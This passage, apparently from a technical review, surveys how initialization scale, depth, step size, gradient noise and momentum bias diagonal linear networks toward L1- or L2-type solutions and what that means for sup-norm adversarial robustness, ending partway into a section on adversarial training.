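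Azulay and colleagues describe the initialization by the product of the two layers' starting values and a shape s, which is 0 when the values are equal and approaches ±1 as one becomes much larger than the other. For a fixed product, imbalance always moves the solution towards the one with the smallest L2 norm, and so tends to raise the L1 norm. They simulated sparse regression with 100 data points, 1,000 features and five nonzero true weights. When s was close to 1, the test error stayed high even with a very small product. They note that their analysis extends to classification with the exponential loss, where an unbalanced network would need to reach a much smaller loss to leave the kernel regime.

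Unequal learning rates have the same effect. If the layers have learning rates η_u and η_v, rescaling the parameters replaces u₀² + v₀² with √(η_v/η_u)·u₀² + √(η_u/η_v)·v₀². Giving one of two equal layers a learning rate 100 times as large multiplies the effective α by about 2.2. For a given product u₀v₀, the effective α is smallest when u₀²/η_u = v₀²/η_v. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, found the same balance condition in a linear network with a single hidden neuron. They concluded that linear networks learn features rapidly only from balanced initializations, but that some nonlinear networks learn them faster from unbalanced ones.

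### Width as initialization scale

A wider network also behaves like one with a larger α. Suppose each weight is the sum of k copies, w_i = Σ_j (u₊,ij² − u₋,ij²), and copy j starts at α_j. All copies of a coordinate receive the same gradient, so each contributes 2α_j² sinh(4G_i), and the sum is the weight of a single copy with

α² = α₁² + … + α_k².

This holds exactly at depth 2, even if the copies start at different random values, provided every coordinate has the same sum. A network with 100 copies per coordinate, all starting at 0.1, trains like a single copy starting at 1. In the running example, this lowers the margin from 2.04 to 1.50 in regression, and from 2.78 to 1.60 in classification at a loss of 10^-8. To keep the same solution as the width k grows, the starting values must shrink in proportion to 1/√k.

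### Coordinates that start at different scales

If coordinate i starts at its own scale α_i, a depth-2 network with small starting values implicitly penalizes each unit of |w_i| by about log(1/α_i²). A larger starting scale reduces this penalty only modestly, from 13.8 at α_i = 0.001 to 9.2 at α_i = 0.01. If all the scales shrink by the same factor, the ratio between any two coordinates' penalties approaches 1, and the total penalty becomes proportional to the ordinary L1 norm. This need not happen if one scale shrinks faster than the others. When one coordinate starts at α² and the rest at α, its penalty per unit stays twice as large as theirs however small α becomes.

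Beyond depth 2, differences in the starting values survive even when all of them shrink by a common factor s. The weighted L1 norm in the theorem of Zhao and colleagues is

Σ (p_i⁺ w_i⁺ + p_i⁻ w_i⁻),

where w_i⁺ and w_i⁻ are the positive and negative parts of w_i. To see where the prices come from, take depth 3 and write one weight as a product abc, with starting values sa₀, sb₀ and sc₀. Let c₀ be the smallest in absolute value, and a₀ and b₀ positive. While all weights are negligible, the gradient g is constant. The factor c changes at the rate abg, and gradient flow keeps a² − c² and b² − c² fixed, so a and b are functions of c. Integrating the equation for c from its start to infinity gives the distance that the feature has to cover:

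p⁺ = ∫ dx / [√(x² + a₀² − c₀²) · √(x² + b₀² − c₀²)], from c₀ to ∞.

The distance p⁻ is the same integral from −∞ to c₀. At depth D the denominator has D − 1 such roots. The weight reaches ordinary size after time p/(s|g|), the distance divided by the speed, so a feature with a longer distance needs a stronger correlation with the targets to enter first. The rest of the argument follows the step-by-step process at depth 2, with the thresholds +1 and −1 replaced by p_i⁺ and −p_i⁻.

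For starting values in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, the integrals give p⁺ = 0.605 and p⁻ = 1.209. A negative weight on this feature is penalized exactly twice as much as a positive one of the same size, because c starts positive and must first cross zero. If all three factors start at c₀, p⁺ is 1/c₀, the same value as in the earlier two-point example. The theorem excludes ties for the smallest factor because a single product of equal factors can never change sign.

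In a two-layer network, the penalty per unit of weight depends on how the model parameterizes each weight, not on the parameters' initial values. The penalty is 1 for a weight written as ab and 1/2 for one written as 2ab, whether the weight is positive or negative.

The theorem describes a limit that standard-precision arithmetic cannot approach closely, so Zhao and colleagues used high-precision software to test a two-layer version with starting values of order 10^-60. The weights stopped at the predicted saddle points. The proof assumes gradient flow, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to finite steps or to optimizers such as Adam.

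### The perturbations a weighted norm protects against

The weighted norm has its own worst-case perturbation. Suppose an attacker can change coordinate j by at most ρp_j, so that the allowed perturbations form a box with unequal sides. If positive and negative weights have the same price, the largest change in the prediction is

ρ Σ p_j|w_j|.

Among all exact fits, the one with the smallest weighted L1 norm is therefore the least sensitive to perturbations from this box. The box is wide along coordinates that the norm weights heavily and narrow along those it weights lightly. Starting a coordinate at a large value thus has the same effect as assuming that an attacker can hardly change it. If p⁺ and p⁻ differ, the box is not centred at zero. Coordinate j may rise by up to ρp_j⁺ and fall by up to ρp_j⁻, and the network minimizes the largest increase in its prediction that these changes can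 cause.

A numerical example from Zhao and colleagues shows the trade-off. The inputs are (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0.1, 0.7), with targets 1 and 0. Minimizing the ordinary L1 norm gives the weights (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20). Halving the penalty on the first weight changes the solution to (1, 0, 0, −0.71).

| Exact fit | Largest change, all coordinates within ρ | Largest change, first coordinate within ρ/2 |
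|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20) | 1.63ρ | 1.63ρ |
| (1, 0, 0, −0.71) | 1.71ρ | 1.21ρ |

The second fit is about 5% more sensitive to an ordinary sup-norm perturbation but 26% less sensitive if the attacker can move the first coordinate only half as far. In other cases, the increase in sensitivity to ordinary perturbations can be larger. In general, the L1 norm of the weighted solution is at most the smallest possible L1 norm multiplied by the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest.

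This suggests using unequal initialization when the noise level of each input is known. In a depth-D network with equal layers, a coordinate that starts at cα has a penalty coefficient proportional to 1/c^(D−2). To guard against an attacker who can move one coordinate twice as far as the others, one would start that coordinate at half the others' scale in a depth-3 network, and at about 92% of it in a depth-10 network. At depths like 10, even small accidental differences in the starting values change the perturbation box considerably.

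### Finite steps

Gradient descent with a finite step size η also changes the effective α, and the change is easy to calculate at depth 2. Most papers on this question store each weight as w_i = u_i v_i, with v_i starting at zero, which trains like the network with u₊ and u₋. (Their conventions for α differ by constant factors.) Let r_i = ηg_i. One step adds r_i v_i to u_i and r_i u_i to v_i. This multiplies u_i + v_i by 1 + r_i and u_i − v_i by 1 − r_i, and therefore

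u_i² − v_i² is multiplied by 1 − r_i².

Under gradient flow this quantity is constant and plays the role of α². With finite steps it shrinks whenever the gradient is nonzero and |r_i| is below √2. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, call the accumulated fall in its logarithm the gain. They proved that if training reaches an exact fit, that fit minimizes nearly the same penalty as under gradient flow, with α² replaced in each coordinate by the shrunken α_i². This result holds for any sequence of step sizes for which training converges, but they proved convergence only for step sizes below a bound that depends on the data.

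For small α, the penalty per unit of |w_i| is then about log(1/α²) plus the gain of coordinate i. A uniform gain brings the penalty closer to the L1 norm, but full-batch gradient descent, which uses all training points in each step, tends to produce an uneven gain and therefore a weighted norm. With uncorrelated Gaussian features, the first full-batch gradient is roughly proportional to the true weights, so the gain concentrates on the features that the sparse solution needs and increases the penalty on them.

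Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one or a few training points per step, has a more even gain because the gradient from a single point has about the same mean square in every coordinate, whether or not the feature matters. With Gaussian inputs, the total gain is also proportional to η/b, where b is the number of points per step, so single-point steps give about n times the total gain of full-batch steps.

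In experiments with 20 points, 30 features and three nonzero true weights, larger steps consistently lowered the test loss of single-point stochastic gradient descent and raised it for full-batch gradient descent. The contrast was greatest just below the step size at which training diverges, where the loss oscillates for a long time and the gain becomes very large. Even and colleagues could not analyse the gain over a whole run, so their explanation relies on the observation that the first few steps largely determine its distribution. Since the sparse solution was also the smallest-L1 fit, large steps should make stochastic training more robust to sup-norm perturbations and full-batch training less robust on data of this kind.

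### Stable solutions and the means of the features

On other data, large full-batch steps can lead to sparser solutions. Nacson, Ravichandran and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks*, proved that when the features do not have mean zero, a large step size can move training into the rich regime even where gradient flow would stay in the kernel regime. Their argument relies on stability, since gradient descent with step size η can settle only at a minimum whose largest curvature is at most 2/η. At a sharper minimum, it overshoots by more each time.

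For w_i = u_i v_i and half the mean squared error, a short calculation turns this into a bound on the weights. Let x̄_i be the mean of feature i over the training points. At an exact fit, the largest curvature is at least Σ x̄_i²(u_i² + v_i²), which is at least 2Σ x̄_i²|w_i|. A stable solution must therefore satisfy

Σ x̄_i²|w_i| ≤ 1/η.

If every feature has mean m, this becomes ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1/(ηm²), and doubling the step size halves the largest sup-norm sensitivity a stable solution can have. If the features have mean zero, the bound places no limit on ‖w‖₁, which is consistent with the different results Even and colleagues found on centered data.

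When the means differ, the bound favours features with small means, which may not be the ones in the L1 solution. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studied such a case, with inputs (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), both with target 3.1. The L1 solution is (0, 0, 3.1), and a denser fit is (2.19, 2.19, 0), with L1 norm 4.38. The left side of the bound is 3.1 for the L1 solution and 2.19 for the denser fit. At η = 0.3 the limit is 3.33, so both are stable. At η = 0.4 the limit is 2.5, which rules out the L1 solution, and every remaining exact fit has an L1 norm at least 27% above the minimum. In the paper's runs, gradient descent came close to the L1 solution at η = 0.3, but at η = 0.4 it oscillated and put more weight on the first two features.

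### Gain and drift

Sanyal and colleagues also showed that the gain alone can give the wrong prediction. Besides the product of u_i + v_i and u_i − v_i, a finite step changes their ratio, whose logarithm rises by

log[(1 + r_i)/(1 − r_i)] = 2r_i + (2/3)r_i³ + …

Gradient flow has only the first term. The accumulated remainder, with its sign reversed, is called the drift. It adds a linear term to the penalty, which lowers the penalty for weights in the direction the gradient has been pushing them. Even and colleagues had treated this term as negligible, which is correct for conservative steps. At r = 0.5 the drift cancels about a third of the gain for a weight of the right sign, and at r = 0.9 more than two thirds.

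Once training starts to oscillate, the gain still rises at every step because it grows with r². The drift grows with r³, so contributions to it from consecutive steps of opposite sign cancel. A long oscillating phase therefore adds to the penalty on the useful features without adding to the compensation.

To test this, Sanyal and colleagues trained on 48 points with 768 features and four nonzero true weights, using a step size of 0.35 for the first 500 passes and 0.05 afterwards. The penalty with both terms predicted the solution of gradient descent, while the penalty without the drift term predicted a much denser one. Gradient flow gave the sparsest solution of the three. They then modified the update so that features with small gradients receive the most gain. The modified update recovered the sparse weights much better than either full-batch or stochastic gradient descent, though they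 proved that it converges only for small steps. The stochastic runs, which used 12 points per step, also failed to recover the weights accurately, so the benefit seen with single-point steps does not extend to every batch size and step size.

### Gradient noise

Noise can lower the effective α even when the steps are small. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, modelled stochastic gradient descent as gradient flow with added random noise of matching size and structure. If the step size is below a data-dependent bound, this process converges with high probability to the exact fit that gradient flow would favour from the smaller scale

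α_i,∞ = α · exp(−2η m_i ∫ L dt).

Here m_i is the mean square of feature i, and the integral adds up the training loss L over the whole run. Slower training thus produces a smaller effective α. The integral grows like log(1/α), and under an additional assumption α_∞/α is at most a power of α, so the benefit is greatest when α is already small. For very large α the noise seems to have no effect, although the evidence for this is only experimental.

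On 40 points with 100 features and five nonzero true weights, stochastic gradient descent reached a lower validation loss than full-batch gradient descent from every α shown, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. In a direct check of the formula, full-batch gradient descent converged to nearly the same solution as a stochastic run when initialized at the α_∞ computed from that run.

Adding random noise to the targets can strengthen the effect, because it acts like a higher loss in the integral, but too much noise slows training or prevents convergence. Another risk is that the factor m_i raises the penalty fastest on features with large values. In the running example, the first feature has mean square 9 and the others 1. At α = 0.01, the formula implies that the network would stop using the first feature, and so lose the best margin, once label noise had reduced that feature's α by a factor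 of about a million. This would take a great deal of noise. Rescaling all features to the same mean square would avoid the problem, but it would also change what a perturbation of size ρ means in the original units.

### Momentum

Momentum adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one. Papazov, Pesme and Flammarion (2024), in *Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks*, showed that the path of training depends mainly on the single quantity

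κ = η/(1 − β)².

A step size of 0.001 with β = 0.9 and a step size of 0.004 with β = 0.8 both give κ = 0.1, so they follow nearly the same path, the second about twice as fast. In a plain linear model that starts at rest, momentum does not change the solution of a regression problem.

Momentum affects the solution a diagonal network reaches because u_i² − v_i² is no longer constant. In the equations of Papazov and colleagues, this difference shrinks at the relative rate 2κg_i², to first order in κ. Momentum therefore acts much like a larger step size, with more shrinkage where the gradients are larger. The paper proves that suitably small values of κ lead to sparser solutions than gradient flow, and it obtains similar but weaker results with gradient noise. Sparser solutions should have a smaller L1 norm and lower sup-norm sensitivity. The main experiments used 20 points, 30 features and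 five nonzero true weights, and showed a clear effect only when the features had a nonzero mean.

### From regression to classification

The factor 1 − r_i² does not depend on the loss, so finite steps and noisy gradients also lower the effective α in classification. Most of the reduction should happen early, because the gradients fade as the loss falls. At depth 2, differences in the per-unit penalties across coordinates should matter less as the weights grow, since each penalty also contains log|w_i|, which eventually dominates. The network would still converge to the L1 solution, sooner on coordinates with a smaller effective α, but the uneven penalties could still affect the margin at practical losses. Nobody has proved this for the step-size and noise effects, and Pesme and colleagues named the logistic and exponential losses as an open question in 2021. At depth 3 and beyond, early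 differences between coordinates can become permanent, as in the two-point example with unequal initialization, so large or noisy steps at the start of training could determine which classifier the network ends with.

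## Robustness after ordinary training: predictions and measurements

Ordinary training means minimizing the loss on the unperturbed training points. For classification with the exponential loss, the results so far predict how the final loss, α and depth affect the sup-norm margin of a diagonal network trained this way. The table assumes equal starting values, steps small enough that training resembles gradient flow, and data whose L1 and L2 solutions differ.

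| Change | Expected effect on the sup-norm margin | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lower final loss, depth 1 | Approaches the L2 solution's margin | Any separable data |
| Lower final loss, depth 2 | Approaches the largest possible margin | The L1 solution is unique |
| Lower final loss, depth 3 or more | Usually rises at first, but may end below the L2 solution's margin | Ends at the largest possible margin if the support vectors stay the same |
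| Smaller α, same final loss | Rises | α is not so small that one feature takes over |
| More depth, same final loss, α at most 1 | Rises | The network does not get stuck at a poor stationary point |
| More depth, same final loss, α above 1 | Usually falls | log(1/ε) is not far above α^D |

The first two rows are theorems that hold for every α. The other four rest partly on theorems about large α and partly on small worked examples, so they are expectations rather than general results. All six rows apply only to the training points.

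### From training points to new inputs

A large margin on the training set does not guarantee that a classifier will label a new input correctly or keep the correct label when that input is perturbed.

For Gaussian inputs a short calculation shows what matters instead. If the coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables, the score ⟨w,x⟩ is normal with standard deviation ‖w‖₂, and the worst perturbation shifts it by ρ‖w‖₁. The classifier therefore keeps its prediction on a random input if a standard normal variable exceeds

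ρ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

in absolute value. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, derived the exact error under perturbation when the true label is the sign of a single coordinate and the attacker may not change that coordinate. Apart from ρ, it depends only on the angle between w and the true weights w*, and on this norm ratio with the relevant coordinate left out of the L1 norm.

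A classifier with k equal weights has a norm ratio of √k. At ρ = 0.1, it keeps half of its predictions if k is about 45. A dense weight vector with normally distributed entries in 8,000 dimensions has a ratio of about 71. At the same ρ, it keeps a prediction only if the input's score is more than seven standard deviations from zero, which almost never happens.

In the same setting, robustness on the training points and robustness on new inputs can differ widely. One example has 1,000 training points in 8,000 dimensions, labelled by the sign of the first coordinate. The true classifier w* = (1, 0, …, 0) has a sup-norm margin of only about 0.001, because some training point is bound to have a first coordinate that close to zero. The smallest-L2 exact fit to the labels +1 and −1 spreads its weight over all coordinates and has a margin of about 0.037. At ρ = 0.03, no perturbation changes its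 prediction on any training point, but it keeps only about 3% of its predictions on new inputs. The true classifier, whose training margin is about thirty times smaller, is never wrong on new inputs if the attacker must leave the true label unchanged.

### Guarantees for small L1 and small L2 norms

The bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues concern the robust error, which is the probability that some perturbation within radius ρ makes the classifier wrong on a new input. They assume that a linear classifier w* labels every input correctly even after perturbation. With n training points, their bound for classifiers of small L1 norm has the main term

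‖w*‖₁ · (√(2 log 2d) · max‖x‖∞ + ρ) / (2√n),

and for classifiers of small L2 norm it is

‖w*‖₂ · (max‖x‖₂ + √d · ρ) / (2√n).

Both maxima run over the training inputs, and both bounds include a further term that is the same in each and shrinks like 1/√n. (For the bounds to mean anything, w* needs a fixed scale, such as a score of at least 1 on every perturbed input.)

The first part of each bracket measures how easily classifiers of that norm could fit random labels. The second part accounts for the perturbations. The factor √d in the L2 bound is the largest possible ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm.

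Which bound is smaller depends on how many nonzero entries the inputs and the true weights have. Suppose d = 1,000, every nonzero entry has size 1, and a dense vector has 1,000 nonzero entries while a sparse one has 10. The main terms, without their common factor of 1/(2√n), are as follows.

| True weights | Inputs | Small L1 norm | Small L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 3,900 + 1,000ρ | 1,000 + 1,000ρ |
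| Sparse | Dense | 39 + 10ρ | 100 + 100ρ |
| Dense | Sparse | 3,900 + 1,000ρ | 100 + 1,000ρ |
| Sparse | Sparse | 39 + 10ρ | 10 + 100ρ |

In the first row, the bounds differ only by the logarithmic factor, and Tsilivis and colleagues expect the two kinds of classifier to perform about equally well once ρ is large. With sparse weights and dense inputs, the L1 bound is smaller at every radius. When both weights and inputs are sparse, the L2 bound is smaller without perturbations, but the L1 bound becomes smaller once ρ exceeds about 0.32.

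In the third row, the L2 norm is the better choice even under sup-norm perturbations. Every coordinate matters a little and each input has only a few nonzero entries, so a sparse classifier ignores most of the evidence. The perturbation terms are equal for the two norms, and the assumption that w* labels robustly keeps ρ too small for them to dominate. An input with ten entries of size 1 has a score of at most 10, while a perturbation can change the score by 1,000ρ, so w* can only label robustly if ρ is below 0.01. At such radii, the L1 bound is more than thirty times the L2 bound.

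A smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error, and these bounds are loose. In the second row, the main term of the L1 bound falls below 1 at about 380 training points, and that of the L2 bound only at 2,500, when there are already more points than dimensions. In Tsilivis and colleagues' simulations of adversarial training, small L1 norms had a larger advantage in the dense–dense case than the bounds had suggested.

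The L2 bound also does not cover the classifier that ordinary gradient descent on w finds. The bounds apply to classifiers that maximize the margin on perturbed training points, under a limit on the L1 or L2 norm. Perturbing the points lowers the margin of every classifier of L1 norm 1 by the same ρ, so it does not change which one is best. The L1 bound therefore covers the L1 solution that a depth-2 network approaches in ordinary training. Under the L2 limit, perturbing the points does change which classifier is best, and ordinary gradient descent on w finds a different one, which may already fail on perturbed training points.

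### What an exact fit can cost

Donhauser and colleagues showed that training to the limit can itself reduce robustness, even without any noise. The effect is unsurprising with noisy labels, since an exact fit reproduces the noise and perturbations amplify the resulting errors.

Their regression theorem concerns Gaussian inputs, noiseless targets ⟨w*,x⟩ with ‖w*‖₂ = 1, and L2 perturbations that leave the true target unchanged. Write w⊥ for the part of w orthogonal to w*. The expected worst squared error on a new input is

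‖w − w*‖₂² + 2ρ√(2/π) ‖w⊥‖₂ ‖w − w*‖₂ + ρ²‖w⊥‖₂².

Without perturbations, only the first term remains. The exact fit with the smallest L2 norm minimizes this term among ridge estimates (fits with a penalty on the squared L2 norm). Perturbations add extra error from w⊥. A stronger ridge penalty shrinks w⊥ faster than it worsens the fit along w*, so some penalty is better than none. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect.

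The smallest-L2 exact fit is easy to compute because it is the projection of w* onto the space spanned by the inputs. With eight times as many dimensions as points, ‖w − w*‖₂² is 0.875 and ‖w⊥‖₂² is 0.109. At ρ = 0.4 the expected worst error is 1.09, compared with 1 for the useless predictor w = 0.

For sup-norm perturbations and a w* with a single nonzero weight, the same formula holds with ‖w⊥‖₁ in place of ‖w⊥‖₂. In 8,000 dimensions, ‖w⊥‖₁ is about 24, and the expected worst error rises to about 10 even at ρ = 0.1. This error depends on which exact fit training selects. With 1,000 noiseless points, the smallest-L1 fit is almost certainly w*, which has no error. A diagonal network with a small enough α would find this fit, and stopping early would not improve it.

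Robustness is harder to achieve in classification, because even noiseless labels do not determine w*. Donhauser and colleagues studied adversarial training with sup-norm perturbations, again with labels that depend on one coordinate. They proved formulas for the robust error in high dimensions, which show that a positive ridge penalty gives a lower error than letting the penalty go to zero. In simulations with eight times as many dimensions as points, the error kept rising as they weakened the penalty, long after the classifier had fitted all perturbed training points. Running gradient descent for longer without a penalty also raised the error.

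They support their explanation with simulations but do not prove it. Under a strong penalty, the weights stay small and the loss is almost linear, so training favours a large average score and a small L1 norm. Putting weight on the one relevant coordinate achieves both. Without a penalty, the training points with the smallest scores dominate training. In high dimension the points are nearly orthogonal to each other, so raising the score of a particular point requires weights fitted to that point, and the classifier becomes dense. Flipping a moderate share of the labels lowered the robust error of the unpenalized classifier, because it could then no longer fit every perturbed point. A well-chosen penalty still gave a lower robust error.

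This makes the second row of the table of predictions uncertain. At depth 2, a lower loss leads to a larger sup-norm margin by the same means, raising the smallest scores. If the true rule uses one coordinate and some training points lie close to its boundary, the last part of that gain may come from weights that don't help on new inputs. The L1 norm limits the total size of such weights, but nobody has measured how much this limits the harm they do.

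Donhauser and colleagues also tested ordinary logistic regression with sup-norm perturbations at test time. They saw no benefit from a ridge penalty, but this result is uninformative because, with more dimensions than data points, the robust error had already reached its maximum, as expected from the norm ratio of 71. In a separate experiment, they trained networks with one hidden layer on images of handwritten 1s and 3s, after removing all images that were hard to fit. Stopping early gave clearly better accuracy under sup-norm attack than training to convergence.

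For noisy data there is now a much more general result. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, considered every estimator that fits all training targets to within a tolerance t, whatever method produced it. The true function is smooth, the dimension stays fixed and the number of points grows. Without perturbations, an exact fit need not worsen the best achievable rate of convergence, as earlier work had shown. With perturbations, the error of any such estimator includes an extra term of the order of

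the average over inputs x of E[ max (|noise_i| − t)₊² ],

where the maximum runs over the training points within distance ρ of x, and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The reason is simple. An attacker can move the input onto a nearby training point, where the estimator has to reproduce that point's noise.

More data makes this worse because more training points come within reach, and the largest noise value among N of them grows roughly like the square root of log N. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. If t is large enough, the extra term is negligible and the estimator can be as robust as any other.

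The theorem doesn't transfer directly to diagonal networks, because these networks compute linear functions. A linear function cannot bend sharply around each training point, and it cannot fit all the noisy points when they outnumber the dimensions. When the dimension exceeds the number of points, it fits the noise by adding weight, so we need to know how fast the L1 norm grows.

### How the L1 norm grows with the sample

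*Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) derives how the solution's norm scales with data for exact fits that minimize an Lp norm, (Σ|w_i|^p)^(1/p), with p above 1 and at most 2. The inputs are Gaussian, with more dimensions d than samples n, and the targets may be noisy. The scaling depends on the competing effects of two groups of coordinates. The few with nonzero true weights have correlations with the targets that grow in proportion to n, while the many with zero true weights correlate only by chance, in proportion to √n.

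In small samples the irrelevant coordinates dominate. The L1 norm of the fit then grows like √n. In large samples the true weights dominate, and what happens next depends on p. Below p = 1.5 the L1 norm levels off. Above 1.5 it continues to grow, in proportion to

n^(1 − 1/(2(p−1))),

which is about n^0.44 at p = 1.9.

The sample size at which the change occurs also depends strongly on p. By their formula, it is near d^(2(p−1)/p) when there is one true weight of size 1 and little noise. For d = 50,000, this is about 7 points at p = 1.1, 1,400 at p = 1.5 and 28,000 at p = 1.9. If the single weight is replaced by 50 equal weights with the same total L2 norm, the change at p = 1.5 occurs at about 5,000 points.

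To apply this to depth-2 diagonal networks, Zhang and Louis matched each α to the p whose norm varies with sparsity most like the penalty Q. They did so by computing how fast Q increases as a vector of fixed L2 norm spreads over more coordinates. The match is approximate but needs no data.

| α | Matching p | L1 norm of the fit as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | Levels off almost at once |
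| 0.066 | 1.5 | Grows like √n, then levels off |
| 0.229 | 1.9 | Grows like √n, then slightly more slowly |

The last column follows from the formulas for Lp norms. In experiments with 50,000 dimensions, the norms of the trained networks showed the same pattern. With a small α they flattened after the transition, and with α = 0.229 they grew like √n over the whole range.

The worst squared error of an exact fit on a training point is proportional to ‖w‖₁², so ten times as much data would make this error about ten times larger at α = 0.229, though the extra data would also improve predictions on unperturbed inputs. At α = 0.001, the error would barely increase. The advantage of a small α in regression should therefore grow with the sample size, at least while d exceeds n.

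The theory covers the squared loss, and Zhang and Louis leave classification to future work. When the targets were noisy, the pattern for small α depended on the learning rate. At α = 0.001 and the highest noise level, the norm rose and then fell back towards a plateau with a learning rate of 0.001, but it grew throughout with a rate of 0.1. Zhang and Louis suggest that large steps and noise act like a temperature that spreads weight over irrelevant coordinates. Another possible explanation is the uneven gain that Even and colleagues found for large full-batch steps.

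### Measured margins

The most direct measurements of robustness after ordinary training come from experiments by Faghri and colleagues in 2021. They drew training inputs from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions and labelled them with a random dense linear classifier. The ratio of dimensions to training points, d/n, ranged from 1 to 32, so the training sets had between 100 and 3 points. They ran every method for 10,000 steps with tuned settings and three random seeds. To measure robustness, they attacked each classifier at increasing radii and found the largest radius at which it still classified every training point correctly. They also computed the margins directly and used a convex solver to find the largest possible margin.

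As the theory predicts, coordinate descent gave the largest sup-norm margin and gradient descent the largest Euclidean margin. Sign descent was most robust when the sum of the attacker's absolute changes was limited. Adding a very small explicit penalty on the L1, L2 or largest-entry norm of w led to the same three classifiers.

The differences grew with d/n, since fewer training points leave more room for different solutions.

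For a single Gaussian input in 100 dimensions, the L2 solution has a sup-norm margin of ‖x‖₂²/‖x‖₁ ≈ 1.25, and the L1 solution has a margin equal to the largest absolute coordinate, about 2.75. The ratio is about 2.2, compared with 5.5 in the worst case for 100 dimensions. On data like this, changing depth and α could therefore at most roughly double the margin of a plain linear classifier.

Coordinate descent did not quite reach the optimum in 10,000 steps. Faghri and colleagues note that it approached the L1 solution more slowly than gradient descent approached the L2 solution.

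They also trained a two-layer linear convolutional network, which slides one set of weights across the input and uses a second set to combine the results. A Fourier transform turns this network into a diagonal one, so training should minimize the L1 norm of the learned function's Fourier coefficients. The network should then be maximally robust to perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are all at most ρ in magnitude.

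Unlike a sup-norm limit on the original input, this limit lets an attacker in 100 dimensions change a single coordinate by 10ρ but shift all coordinates together by only ρ/10. In the transformed coordinates, however, the problem has the same form as for a depth-2 diagonal network under sup-norm attack, except that the weights are complex numbers.

The network approached the largest possible margin slowly, and a small gap remained after 10,000 steps, whereas training with an explicit penalty on the Fourier coefficients closed it. Faghri and colleagues suspect that the training time was too short. That would fit the theory for depth 2, in which getting very close to the L1 solution requires extremely small losses. But they tried only one architecture and did not vary the initialization scale, so their results don't show whether the gap came from slow convergence or an unfavourable α.

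All these measurements were made on training points. The inputs and true weights are both dense, and in that case the bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues show little difference on new data between classifiers with small L1 norm and those with small L2 norm. So the classifiers with twice the training margin may have been no more robust on new data.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied depth, α or stopping time in a diagonal network and then measured its sup-norm robustness after ordinary training. Several come close. Moroshko and colleagues varied all three but recorded norms and directions, mostly on three-point datasets. Zhang and Louis varied α and recorded norms in regression. Tsilivis and colleagues trained diagonal networks without perturbations, as a baseline for adversarial training, but tested them only on unperturbed inputs.

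Related work on nonlinear networks leaves the same gap. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) compared robustness from initialization to the end of training, for quadratic targets and unlimited data. They found that training in the linearized regime can reduce robustness if the random initialization has the wrong scale. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) describes one way this can happen. If the data lie in a subspace, the weights keep their random initial values in directions orthogonal to it throughout training. A smaller initialization lowers an upper bound on the network's sensitivity in those directions.

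The diagonal networks considered here do not have that mechanism. If a coordinate is zero in every training input, its effective weight starts at zero and stays there for any α. Any benefit of a small α must come from coordinates that are nonzero in at least one training input, so results for the nonlinear networks cannot replace the missing measurement.

The experiment would take little compute, because the sign attack and a linear program remove the need to search for perturbations. One could train networks of depths 1, 2, 3 and 10 on 100 Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with labels that depend on ten coordinates.

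Values of α from 0.01 to 3 would cover training both inside and outside the kernel regime. At a loss of 10^-8, the scores are about 18, and the L2 solution reaches those scores with weights of typical size 0.2. A depth-2 network should leave the kernel regime when 2α² falls to about 0.2, which happens at α ≈ 0.3. Deeper networks could be compared both at equal α and at equal α^D. Saving each network at losses of 10^-2, 10^-4, 10^-8 and 10^-16 would show the effect of stopping time, though reaching 10^-16 may require dividing the gradient by the loss.

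For each saved network, one would record the sup-norm margin as a fraction of the largest possible margin, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, and the robust error on fresh inputs at several perturbation radii. Repeating the runs with sparse inputs, dense true weights and a few wrong labels would test the four cases of Tsilivis and colleagues and show how much an exact fit harms robustness.

The most informative result would be a disagreement between the training margin and the robust error on new inputs. If the margin did not rise as α fell from 3 to 0.1 at depth 2, something would be wrong with the account of training. If the margin rose but the robust error stayed the same, the theory would be correct about the training points, but choosing α and depth by the training margin would not improve robustness on new inputs.

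## Adversarial training on a diagonal network

Adversarial training optimizes directly for robustness, which ordinary training produces only as a by-product. At every step, it replaces each training point with its worst perturbation within a radius ρ and lowers the loss on the perturbed points. For linear classifiers under sup-norm perturbations, this loss has a simple exact form, so we can compare how a plain linear model and a diagonal network minimize it.

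### The adversarial exponential loss

The worst perturbation lowers y⟨w,x⟩ by ρ‖w‖₁. The exponential loss on a point therefore rises from exp(−y⟨w,x⟩) to exp(−y⟨w,x⟩ + ρ‖w‖₁), and the sum over the training set is

L_ρ(w) = Σ exp(−y⟨w,x⟩ + ρ‖w‖₁) = exp(ρ‖w‖₁) · L(w),

where L is the ordinary loss. Taking logarithms gives

log L_ρ(w) = log L(w) + ρ‖w‖₁.

Adversarial training of a linear model is thus ordinary training on the logarithm of the loss L, with an L1 penalty of strength ρ. Such a penalty normally keeps the weights finite, but it may not here because log L can fall without limit. Along a direction with sup-norm margin M, log L eventually falls by M for each unit of L1 norm, while the penalty rises by ρ. If ρ is below ρ*, the largest sup-norm margin the data allow, some direction still drives the adversarial loss to zero, and the weights diverge as in ordinary training.

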